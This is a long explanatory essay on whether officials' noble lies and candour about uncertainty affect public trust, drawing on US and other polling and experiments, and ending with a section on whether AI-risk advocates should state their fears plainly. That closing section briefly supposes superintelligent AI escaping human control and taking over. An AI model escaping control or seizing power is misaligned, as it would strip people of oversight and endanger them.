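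*Political fact checking and its effects on public attitudes* reports an experiment with 2,236 people in China, in which exposing false good news left support for the government unchanged or higher. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang and Huang's result. People may not hold the government responsible for a flattering story, whereas a denial is the government's own statement about its plans. The two experiments also emphasise different outcomes. Citizens can keep supporting a government whose word they no longer trust, much as players in Levine and Schweitzer's games warmed to a kind liar but checked what he told them. Some people may also hesitate to criticise an authoritarian government in a survey, which would hide part of any fall in support.

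## Did noble lies cause the fall in trust since 2020?

Americans trust scientists, doctors and health agencies less than they did when the pandemic began, and some critics blame official statements about masks and herd immunity. Those statements may have reduced trust somewhat, but there is little evidence that they caused most of the fall. They can't explain one of the steepest declines, which came among Democrats after new leaders took over federal health policy in 2025.

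### How far trust fell

The size of the fall depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The largest falls appear in surveys by a group of universities now called the Civic Health and Institutions Project, or CHIP50, which began surveying Americans online in April 2020. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, combined 24 rounds of these surveys, covering 443,455 people. The share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Esty (2025), in *Is There a Crisis of Trust in Science and Medicine?*, reports that it was still just over 40% in April 2025. Between April 2020 and April 2025, the figure for scientists and researchers fell from 58% to about 36%.

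A change in the survey question may account for some of the fall. Until August 2022 the researchers asked whether doctors and hospitals would do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak, and after that whether they would "do what is right". In 2023 the researchers put both questions to 4,001 people and found that the answers were strongly correlated, but strongly correlated answers can still have different averages. The surveys also used commercial online panels rather than a random sample.

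The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reanalysed the CHIP50 data. Its *Appendix* (2026) shows that before 2023 the share who trusted doctors and hospitals "a lot" fell by 22 percentage points, but the share who trusted them either "a lot" or "some" fell by only 6. Many people had apparently moved from strong to moderate trust. Trust in the CDC fell by nearly 20 points on either measure. In its own surveys of a randomly recruited panel, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 87% of Americans were confident in August 2026 that their own doctor or nurse gave them trustworthy information, about the same as in 2023.

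*Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) reports four smaller surveys of 672 to 856 people each. The share with high confidence in the CDC, meaning a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, was 82% in early February 2020, 68% in May 2020, 56% in June 2022 and 60% in September 2024.

Confidence in scientists fell less. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, report Pew Research Center surveys of Americans' confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence was 87% in April 2020, 73% in October 2023 and 77% in October 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,111 people.

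There is less evidence on how trust changed in other countries. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026) describes a survey by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues of nearly 72,000 people in 68 countries. Average trust in scientists was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the United States was in the top third. The team collected data only once, in 2022 and 2023, so the survey can't show whether trust had fallen. In Britain, the share of people who trusted science "a lot" fell from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026, though 84% still had at least some trust. Few British people can have lost trust because of what Fauci said about masks, so trust can evidently fall a long way for other reasons.

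### The fall among Democrats

Researchers at Harvard and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, polled 2,205 American adults between 19 March and 1 April 2026. *One Year In* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2026) reports that 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. The figure had stayed between 74% and 78% in similar polls from 2022 to 2025.

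| Share who trusted the CDC's recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

After nearly five years of hearing Fauci's critics accuse him of lying, 92% of Democrats still trusted the CDC in spring 2025. They lost that trust during Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s first full year as health secretary. In a poll about federal health agencies' recent actions, 68% of the public agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations. That complaint is almost the opposite of accusing leaders of a noble lie, since a noble liar doesn't believe what he tells the public.

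The poll may exaggerate the fall. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* points out that the pollsters asked about the CDC after two explicitly political questions, which may have encouraged people to answer as party supporters. Annenberg's researchers, who ask about trust before anything else, found a smaller drop in confidence in the CDC, from 72% in September 2024 to 61% in August 2026.

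The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found a similar partisan reversal when they surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August 2026. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 16% had high trust in federal information about health care, down from 26% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government fell from 72% to 41%, while the share of Republicans rose from 26% to 49%. The Republican figure had been 48% in September 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, so it fell under Joe Biden and then recovered.

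Republicans might have regained trust because the officials they considered liars had left, but that wouldn't explain why trust rose and fell with the presidency across so many subjects. Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) notes that the parties now differ even in how much they trust federal information about crime and the budget. Vaccines are the exception, since about six in ten people in each party have little or no trust in what the government says about them.

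### Did people change their minds or their parties?

Before 2025, Republicans accounted for most of the loss of confidence in scientists. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence fell from 85% in April 2020 to 63% in December 2021, and was 65% in October 2025. Among Democrats, the share was 91% in April 2020 and 90% in October 2025.

Such a gap can open without anyone changing their mind about scientists. Suppose each party has 100 members, and 80 in each trust scientists. If 10 distrustful Democrats and 10 trusting Republicans swap parties, trust rises to 90% among Democrats and falls to 70% among Republicans. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues think something like this explains part of the gap that has emerged over the past fifty years (*Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, 2026). Religious people, who tend to trust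 scientists less, have moved towards the Republicans, and university graduates, who tend to trust them more, have moved towards the Democrats.

But people who switch parties don't change the national average, which fell by 10 points in Pew's surveys between April 2020 and December 2021. *American Trust in Science & Institutions in the Time of COVID-19* (Hatton, Barry and colleagues, 2022) also shows that many Republicans changed their minds. The researchers interviewed the same people four times between April 2020 and summer 2021, and classified them by the party they had named before joining the study. Republicans' trust in the CDC for information about the pandemic fell from 75% to 43%, and much of the fall came after the November 2020 election.

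Hyde (2026) argues in *Political polarization of trust in science* that the pandemic continued a long polarisation in both directions, rather than causing a general collapse in trust. He thinks people misunderstand how science works, so their ideology can decide which scientific claims they believe. His account fits the long-term record. According to Gallup figures cited by Hatton and colleagues, Republicans had slightly more confidence in science than Democrats in 1975, but by 2021 only 45% of Republicans had confidence in it, compared with 79% of Democrats. His account fits the years since 2020 less well, because trust fell by about 20 points among Republicans in Pew's surveys and barely changed among Democrats.

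Polarisation also doesn't rule out an effect from noble lies. A Republican who stopped trusting the CDC in 2021 may have done so because a commentator he liked kept telling him that Fauci had lied about masks. In Pakistan, news of the CIA's fake vaccination campaign did the most damage where the Taliban had supporters. Fauci's admissions could likewise have damaged trust mainly among people whose political leaders were already attacking him.

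### What people say when pollsters ask why

*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2022 survey of 4,208 adults about why they trusted or distrusted health agencies. People with less than "a great deal" of trust in an agency's information about COVID-19 said which reasons on a list were major ones. For the CDC, 74% cited political influence on its recommendations, 73% too many conflicting recommendations, and 60% the influence of private companies.

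Among people with no trust at all in the CDC, 76% said its restrictions went too far and 57% said they didn't trust the government generally. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a specialist in science communication whom Pearson interviewed, thinks people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than to the science itself. A restaurant owner who lost her business during a lockdown could believe everything the CDC told her about the virus and still resent the agency.

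SteelFisher and colleagues don't report lying as a separate reason for low trust. Someone who thought officials had lied about masks might have chosen political influence or conflicting recommendations instead, so we can't tell from the survey how common that belief was.

Pew came closer to asking about it. In its September 2021 report on COVID-19 restrictions, 61% said it made sense that officials had changed their recommendations, but 51% said the changes made them less confident in the guidance. By early 2022, 57% said changes in guidance made them feel that officials were "holding back" information, according to the newsletter theSkimm. These people suspected dishonesty, but they were responding to changes in guidance in general, which officials may have made because they had learned something new.

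People who already distrust an agency are more likely to see a change of advice as dishonest. *Enhancing Trust in Public Health*, a summary from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, reports that the least trusting people tended to attribute changes during the pandemic to politics, while more trusting people attributed them to science. Roy Perlis, who helps run CHIP50, told Esty that misinformation did much of the damage to trust, but that health experts also hurt themselves by making "very definitive statements" and then retracting them. An expert who is too confident can do that without lying.

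Some people mention lies when they explain their distrust in their own words. *Closing the Gap on COVID-19 Vaccinations in First Responders and Beyond* reports that some of the emergency workers surveyed felt officials had lied to them, for instance about where the virus came from. But Perlis and colleagues got different answers when they asked about doctors and hospitals. They used a language model to sort 200 replies from people with little or no trust. The most common complaints were that doctors put money before patients (35%) and that care was poor or negligent (27.5%), while another 13.5% mentioned outside influence or agendas. Those complaints have little to do with noble lies, though CHIP50's figures on doctors and hospitals are among the most dramatic evidence of lost trust.

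Answers like these are also weak evidence of why people lost trust. Someone who turned against the CDC because his friends did may sincerely cite masks as his reason. Others may have lost trust over the mask episode but since forgotten it, and remember only a general sense that officials were political.

### Did trust fall when the statements came out?

If the exposure of noble lies caused much of the decline, trust should have fallen soon after the main revelations. The polls closest to those dates mostly show no drop. The figures for Fauci and the CDC come from Annenberg's June 2021 survey and its *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Federal Health Officials Items* (2026). The figures for claims that scientists have verified come from AP-NORC.

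| What came out | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020: Fauci says officials had worried about mask shortages | 55% very likely to consider information factual if scientists have verified it (October 2019) | 63% (September 2020) |
| December 2020: Fauci says polls influenced his herd immunity figure | 68% confident in Fauci (August 2020) | 71% (April 2021) |
| June 2021: news outlets publish Fauci's emails | 71% confident in Fauci, 75% in the CDC (April 2021) | 68% and 76% (June 2021) |
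| July 2026: Rand Paul releases Fauci's diary | 55% confident in Fauci (April 2026) | 50% (August 2026) |

Only the last of these changes looks like damage from exposure. The 3-point fall in confidence in Fauci after the emails came out was too small to distinguish from chance. The 5-point fall in 2026 was statistically significant, but most of the news that summer was about the origin of the virus and Fauci's refusal to answer senators' questions. Annenberg had also added 328 people to its panel just before the August survey.

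In surveys by Melchinger and colleagues, confidence in the CDC had already fallen by 14 points between February and May 2020, more than half of the 26-point fall they measured by June 2022. The CDC's reversal of its mask advice on 3 April may have contributed to the early drop, but most people could not yet have heard Fauci's account of the mask shortage.

The comparison is still rough. Vaccines became widely available in early 2021, and gratitude for them could have hidden some loss of trust caused by the remarks about herd immunity. National averages can also hide a fall in one party. In the study by Hatton and colleagues, Republicans lost much of their trust in the CDC between November 2020 and summer 2021. That period included the herd immunity interview, the publication of the emails, a disputed election and the start of Biden's presidency, and four rounds of interviews are too few to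 separate their effects.

### What would settle the question

These polls show that old noble lies didn't cause the fall in trust among Democrats in 2025 and 2026. They also make it unlikely that the exposure of noble lies caused most of the early fall in confidence in the CDC. They don't settle whether Fauci's admissions caused a modest part of the fall among Republicans or gave people who already distrusted him a better reason to.

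Pollsters could compare levels of trust among people who had heard that officials weren't fully truthful about masks and people who hadn't. But people who follow news programmes hostile to Fauci are more likely to have heard this, and probably trusted him less to begin with.

A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could randomly assign people who know little about the episode to three groups. One group would read Fauci's explanation of how the shortage affected the advice, another would read about officials who changed their advice only because of new evidence, and the third would read something unrelated. A few weeks later, everyone would rate their trust in the CDC and say whether they would follow its advice about a new disease. The difference between the first two groups would show how much harm the apparent dishonesty did beyond that caused by changing the advice.

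To apply the result to the whole country, researchers would also need to know how many people had heard about the episode. Suppose, as an invented example, that learning about it lowers confidence in scientists by 10 points, and that 30% of adults had learned about it by December 2021. The episode would then account for 3 points of the 10-point drop that Pew measured. Even this estimate would be uncertain, because most Americans probably have an opinion of Fauci by now, and the few who don't may react differently from the public of 2020.

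Researchers could learn more from the next exposure of a noble lie if they were already interviewing the same large group of people every month. They could then compare states where local television covered the story with states where other news, such as a hurricane, displaced it. If trust and vaccination had followed the same trend in both groups of states before the story broke, and then fell further where it aired, the exposure would be the likely cause.

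## Does openness about uncertainty and bad news cost trust?

The practical case for noble lies depends on the assumption that telling the truth would backfire. If the director in the tablet example could admit the risk to tendons without putting anyone off, she would have little reason to hide it. Psychologists have tested this assumption, mostly by giving people different versions of the same message. They found that admitting uncertainty usually does little to reduce trust, especially when the message gives the uncertainty in numbers. Admitting drawbacks can make people less willing to do what officials want, but it can also make them trust the officials more.

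### Putting a range on a number

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group saw it with a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

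| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no statistically significant effect on either rating, but the vague sentence lowered both. Readers who saw the range could tell that the error was probably no more than about 5%, while readers of the vague sentence had to guess its size. This may not fully explain the result, because doubling or halving the range made little difference in the second experiment.

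Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments and found that adding a range to a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Saying in words that the number was uncertain lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. People's politics didn't change the pattern. In an experiment on migration figures, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range didn't lower their trust any more than it lowered other people's.

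The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a real story saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions about it, the range made the figure seem less certain but didn't reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Van der Bles and Schneider describe a survey experiment on COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, where a range again had at most a slight effect on trust.

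People who learn that an agency's figure may be 5% too high should trust that figure slightly less. The agency has a problem only if they also start to trust the agency less.

### Projected deaths

These results may not apply to an emergency, because unemployment figures rarely frighten people. For *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation and Public Trust in Science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans in five experiments in May and June 2020, when politicians were arguing over models of the pandemic. They found that stressing uncertainty, for example by giving a wide range for projected deaths, lowered trust in science, but only in some contexts. Alarming messages that ignored the uncertainty, by contrast, raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mainly among people who knew less about science, according to Lab News' *Sensational COVID-19 communication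 erodes confidence in science*.

This finding is some of the best experimental evidence for the assumption behind noble lies, because officials who hid their doubts would have won more support for their policies. But Kreps and Kriner also found that the gain could shrink, or turn into a loss of trust, when projections were later reversed. Projections about a new disease are very likely to change, so an official who exaggerates her confidence in them may soon lose the extra support.

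The results may differ from those of the unemployment experiments because of what people thought the numbers were for. A reader can accept that the unemployment rate is between 3.7% and 4.1% without changing what she does. If she learns that a lockdown might prevent 20,000 deaths or 200,000, she has a reason to question the policy as well as the number.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review by Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, concludes that most studies find no loss of trust from giving numerical ranges, a few find a gain, and some, like Kreps and Kriner's, find a loss. *What is trust (in science and scientists) and is it in crisis?* (Seyd, 2025) still describes the direction of the effect as unclear. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (2025) reports five studies with 2,034 people, in which those who saw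 scientists as more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge also trusted them more. But someone may admire humility in general and still dislike hearing "we don't know" during an epidemic.

### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Officials find it harder to admit a side effect than to give a range for an uncertain figure, because a side effect gives people a reason to refuse. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effects of disclosing a vaccine's drawbacks on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Those who read a clear account of the drawbacks were less willing to have the vaccine than those who read a vague, reassuring message, but they trusted the health authorities more. The vague message did not raise acceptance, and it encouraged conspiracy theories.

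These results are stronger evidence against evasion than against lying. A director who falsely announced that the tablet had no serious side effects would sound as clear as an honest official with good news, and she might benefit from both the clarity and the good news until someone exposed her. An experiment that measures trust after a single message also can't show that openness "ensures long-term trust", a claim quoted in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

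The damage candour does to trust probably depends on how bad the news is. In one of the two British experiments in *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, detailed information about real vaccines, including trial results, had no significant effect on the 2,097 participants' worry about side effects or their intention to get vaccinated. These vaccines worked well and rarely did serious harm, so the details contained plenty of good news.

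Leaving out uncertainty can also make people less careful than officials want. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of the wording that different countries used to report COVID-19 test results. Early British wording didn't mention that a test could be wrong, while New Zealand's was more explicit about it. People who read the British wording were the most likely to say that someone with symptoms and a negative test should definitely not self-isolate.

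### Five rules for evidence communication

In 2020 a group of researchers and statisticians led by Michael Blastland proposed five rules for people who want to inform the public rather than persuade it. The table applies each rule to the fever tablet. In these examples, the agency's figure for tendon injuries comes from a trial in which 10 of the 10,000 people who took the tablet tore a tendon.

| Rule | What the tablet leaflet might say |
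|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | "This leaflet is to help you decide whether to take the tablet." |
| Offer balance, not false balance | "It cuts severe illness from 4 in 1,000 people to 2 in 1,000, and tears a tendon in about 1 in 1,000." |
| Disclose uncertainties | "The true rate of tendon injuries could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000." |
| State evidence quality | "These figures come from one large trial, which nobody has yet repeated." |
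| Inoculate against misinformation | "You may hear that the tablet causes infertility. The trial found no sign of this." |

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested all five rules together. In April 2021 they gave unvaccinated British adults either a text based on the National Health Service website, which called COVID-19 vaccines "safe and effective", or a version rewritten to follow the rules. Among the 1,959 people who read one of these, trust in the information averaged 5.28 out of 7 for the original and 5.39 for the rewritten version, a difference that could easily be chance. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ significantly either.

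In a second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power station. This time readers trusted the information in the balanced text more, rating it 4.92 against 4.70 for a persuasive text based on government documents. They also trusted its writers more, at 4.63 against 4.35. Yet people who read the persuasive text were more supportive of building the power station. The persuasive text may have increased support, or the balanced text may have reduced it. The experiment can't show which, because nobody asked participants about the power station beforehand.

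In both experiments, balanced messages helped most with people who were neutral or sceptical at the start. Only the keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of that sample, found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy. This weakens the case for noble lies, because supporters don't need persuading and the people a noble liar most wants to win over are the most likely to notice that a message is trying to persuade them.

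A German survey gives this weaker support. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that almost 35% of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. But when the hesitant people compared sample messages, they found a fully transparent one no more trustworthy than one that gave only the relative benefit. Perhaps they cited missing information partly to explain doubts they already had.

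Following the fourth rule may reduce trust the most. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted a claim less when told that it rested on low-quality research than when told nothing about the research's quality. An agency with poor evidence can therefore gain undeserved trust by not saying that the evidence is poor.

### When the advice changes

Officials sometimes have to admit that their earlier advice was wrong. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) studied how this affects people's opinion of experts. In October 2020 they recruited 190 people in Canada and 110 in the United States. Half read reminders that guidance on COVID-19 had changed, for instance that officials had advised against masks months earlier and now recommended them. The other half read that officials had advised wearing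 masks months earlier and still did.

On a seven-point scale, people who read about the changes rated scientists 0.36 points lower for trustworthiness and 0.44 lower for expertise. They also rated public health authorities 0.47 points lower for expertise and 0.31 lower for trustworthiness, though the difference in trustworthiness was just short of statistical significance. Canadians, but not Americans, also became less willing to download a contact-tracing app.

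The researchers then tested a remedy on 1,399 Americans. Before the reminders, some of them read a 98-word message explaining that better evidence can replace today's best evidence, so an authority that always follows the best science will eventually change its recommendations.

| Trust in public health authorities (1 to 7) | Advice described as consistent | Advice described as changing |
|---|---|---|
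| No forewarning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Forewarning | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Hearing about the changes lowered trust in the authorities by 0.37 points among people who had not been forewarned, but did not lower it among those who had. Willingness to get vaccinated followed a similar pattern. When the advice hadn't changed, forewarned people rated the authorities as somewhat less expert, perhaps because they had been led to expect changes that never came.

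Both descriptions of the mask advice were defensible in late 2020, but the reassuring one left out the reversal that April. Its readers were in effect responding to a palter, a true statement that misleads. Gretton and colleagues had no neutral group, so they could not tell whether the reassuring description raised trust or the reminders of change lowered it. They also point out that the same message may work better from researchers than from an official, because it could sound like an excuse coming from the official.

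The forewarning attributes new advice to new evidence, which would sometimes be misleading too. By Fauci's own account, the early advice on masks was partly about supply, so an agency that explained the reversal by new evidence alone would be misleading people again. De Campos-Rudinsky (2025), in *The principle of stewardship truthful communication for the restoration of trust*, argues that officials should have disclosed from the beginning that masks were scarce and that front-line workers needed to get them first. They could then have changed the advice when supplies improved, without pretending that only the science had changed.

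### Hyde's transparency paradox

In 2025 Bangor University announced a paper by the philosopher Byron Hyde under the headline *Lying increases trust in science, new study finds*, which the Welsh news site Nation.Cymru repeated. The headline came from the paper's own title, but it is misleading because Hyde did not test how lying to people affected their trust.

Hyde (2025), in *Lying increases trust in science*, describes what he calls the transparency paradox, in which trust in science requires transparency, yet transparency about science, medicine and government reduces trust. He resolves it by arguing that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news lowers it. An institution that wanted to maximise trust would therefore make sure it had only good news to report, which might require lying. Hyde regards this conclusion as a sign that something has gone wrong. He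 argues that people lose trust partly because they idealise scientists as unbiased and infallible, so he wants better education about how science works. In an essay that Bangor University also published, he calls the noble lie a "fake solution" and says the truth usually comes out.

The essay's two main examples are Climategate and an American law on doctors' links to drug companies, after which, Hyde says, patients trusted doctors less. Neither is good evidence that volunteering bad news lowers trust. The University of East Anglia didn't choose to publish its researchers' emails, so readers had a reason to wonder what else it was hiding. A patient who learns that her doctor takes money from a drug's manufacturer may be right to trust his prescriptions a little less.

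The vaccine experiments also suggest that Hyde's rule about good and bad news is too simple. Petersen and colleagues found that bad news about a vaccine raised trust in the authorities that disclosed it. This makes sense because officials would rather not admit a vaccine's drawbacks, so admitting them is evidence of honesty. Bad news about the officials themselves, such as a payment from the manufacturer, is also evidence against them, so Hyde's rule fits that kind of news much better.

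John also thinks that the public misunderstands science, but he concludes that scientists have no basic duty to be open. Hyde's answer is more attractive because it treats the misunderstanding as correctable. The forewarning experiment gives Hyde some support, since 98 words about how science works protected trust for a few minutes. Changing how a whole country thinks about scientists would be much harder, and knowledge may not be enough. Seyd reports that people's trust also depends on whether they think scientists are benevolent, truthful and open, and he argues for "warranted" trust, meaning trust that scientists deserve, over trust for its own sake.

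### Compliance now or credibility later

Officials who are tempted to hide bad news have to weigh how many people will follow their advice now against how many will believe them next time. As an invented example, suppose a million people read the director's leaflet, and 70% take the tablet if the leaflet omits the tendon injuries, but only 65% do if it mentions them. With the honest leaflet, 50,000 fewer people take the tablet. Because the tablet prevents 2 severe illnesses per 1,000 people, 100 more people fall severely ill, though 50 fewer tear a tendon.

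Suppose a worse disease arrives a few years later, with a vaccine that prevents 10 severe illnesses per 1,000 people. If the agency's record of honesty leads 1% of the million to accept a vaccine they would otherwise have refused, that prevents 100 severe illnesses and makes up for the earlier loss. If the later vaccine prevents only 2 per 1,000, then 5% would have to accept it for the same reason to make up the loss.

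We know a fair amount from the experiments about the immediate loss, the fall from 70% to 65%. Openness had no detectable effect in the British vaccine experiments but reduced support in the work on death projections, vaccine drawbacks and nuclear power. However, most of these studies recorded what people said they would do, and people who say they will refuse a vaccine sometimes have it anyway.

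There is much less evidence about the later benefit, and most of it comes from studies done in a single sitting. In a British online experiment, people read a vaccine announcement that was either certain or open about uncertainty, and then saw conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust and more of their willingness to get vaccinated. In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of COVID-19 deaths in April 2020, and reminded some of them that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. According to Gretton and colleagues, the people who were reminded found the government less credible and moved their own estimates less towards the projection, even though they were paid for accuracy. Some may simply have been reacting to Trump.

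Wang and Huang's experiment on false denials in China is one of the few to measure later effects, with a follow-up after three weeks. None of these experiments followed people from one emergency to the next, when an honest agency would expect openness to benefit it most. Most also compared openness with a confident message that was never exposed as false. They therefore show how much trust an agency loses through candour when the alternative is a lie that stays hidden, which is the comparison most favourable to noble lies.

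## Should people who warn about AI say exactly what they believe?

Some AI researchers think their field may soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Anyone who believes this and wants others to act may be tempted to understate her fears to seem reasonable, or to overstate them to get a hearing. She doesn't have to bring up extinction in every conversation, but she misleads her listeners if she leaves them with a false idea of how worried she is.

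### The charge of cowardice

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) accused many people in AI safety of hiding their real views. Both worked at Conjecture, an AI company. They kept meeting people who thought it best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, but who were sure nobody would stop it. These people feared that if they called for a stop, politicians would think them extreme and ignore their more modest proposals too. So they promoted the modest proposals and kept quiet about wanting a stop, taking care not to say anything false.

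Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably gives people false beliefs. They also think it is self-defeating, since politicians judge which views are respectable partly by what experts say in public. Suppose that 60 of 100 experts want to stop but only 5 say so. A politician will conclude that the idea is fringe, and the next expert to support it will look like a crank, which wouldn't happen if all 60 spoke up.

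Leahy and Alfour's main example was responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise to build more powerful AI only while their safety measures keep up. One group that promoted the policies described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour complained that many safety researchers praised these policies in public while privately believing that development should stop. As a result, the two say, people kept telling them that hardly anyone in AI safety agreed with them.

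The researchers could reply that they wanted influence only to reduce the danger, but a noble liar would say much the same. Leahy and Alfour want people to be honest even when honesty seems to make disaster more likely, partly because they think people who calculate that lying is safer forget that their lies mislead allies and encourage others to lie.

Their definition of lying is too broad. One reader replied that hiding a belief may be misleading but isn't what most people mean by a lie, and that it isn't dishonest to campaign for one's second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she doesn't pretend $15 is what she really wants. But calling a policy a "pragmatic middle ground" could be a palter, a true statement meant to mislead, if the speaker thinks the policy would leave a large chance of everyone dying and wants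 listeners to assume she is fairly relaxed about the risk.

Leahy and Alfour were also unfair to Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work shaped these policies, when they accused him of the "loudest silence". That same month, Christiano wrote that an effective global pause would reduce the risk further, though he didn't want it to be the only option. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. He had seen three more years of evidence by then, so this doesn't show that he was hiding his views in 2023.

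### Replies from people who work on policy

Habryka and OliviaJ, two users of the forum LessWrong, discussed the accusation at length in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and used to make a similar complaint, but grew more sympathetic to policy staff after moving to Washington. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned extinction. She also found that the risk of extinction took a long time to explain. In a short meeting about a bill, she was tempted to mention it briefly and then talk about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, a danger she also believed in and officials could grasp at once.

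But she also worried about tone. Officials often hear that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that they must balance innovation and safety. A speaker can believe every word of this and still not sound like someone who thinks everyone might die. Listeners notice the speaker's calm and draw conclusions from it. OliviaJ pointed out, though, that people who speak gravely are sometimes ridiculed.

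habryka sympathised with people who couldn't explain their fears in the time they had, but not with people who obscured them when asked. His example was a hearing at which a senator asked Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might come. Matheny answered that he didn't know. habryka thought this evasive, but it could have been sincere, since experts disagree enormously about both questions. An expert who has a rough estimate can avoid the suspicion by giving it and adding that she isn't confident in it.

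The conversation also covered a different kind of concealment, among people who work on AI policy. Many of them come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. The movement's reputation suffered when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by one of the movement's main donors, collapsed in a huge fraud. habryka said that some members in Washington recruited one another into important posts while asking people not to mention how well they knew each other. He feared that the public would find out and never trust them again. Many of them probably meant well, but the experiments on prosocial lies suggest that people can believe someone meant well and still stop trusting what that person says.

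OliviaJ's rule was that people needn't volunteer such connections, but should answer honestly if asked and shouldn't ask others to play them down. This is reasonable for friendships but works less well for the danger itself, because a senator who has never heard that AI might cause human extinction won't know to ask about it. An adviser who supports a bill mainly because of the risk of extinction should therefore say so at least once, even if she spends the rest of the meeting on terrorism.

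### Does plain speaking work?

How much influence people lose by speaking candidly about AI is partly a factual question. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it is usually less than policy staff fear. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what worried them. The boldest thing anyone said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with a far bigger worry, that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

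Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the friend, who was helping to draft the bill, to be more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. The friend thought a milder bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had treated the bill as ordinary business regulation because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

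His better evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The friend also pointed out that bluntness could have worked in 2025 even if it would have been unwise in 2023.

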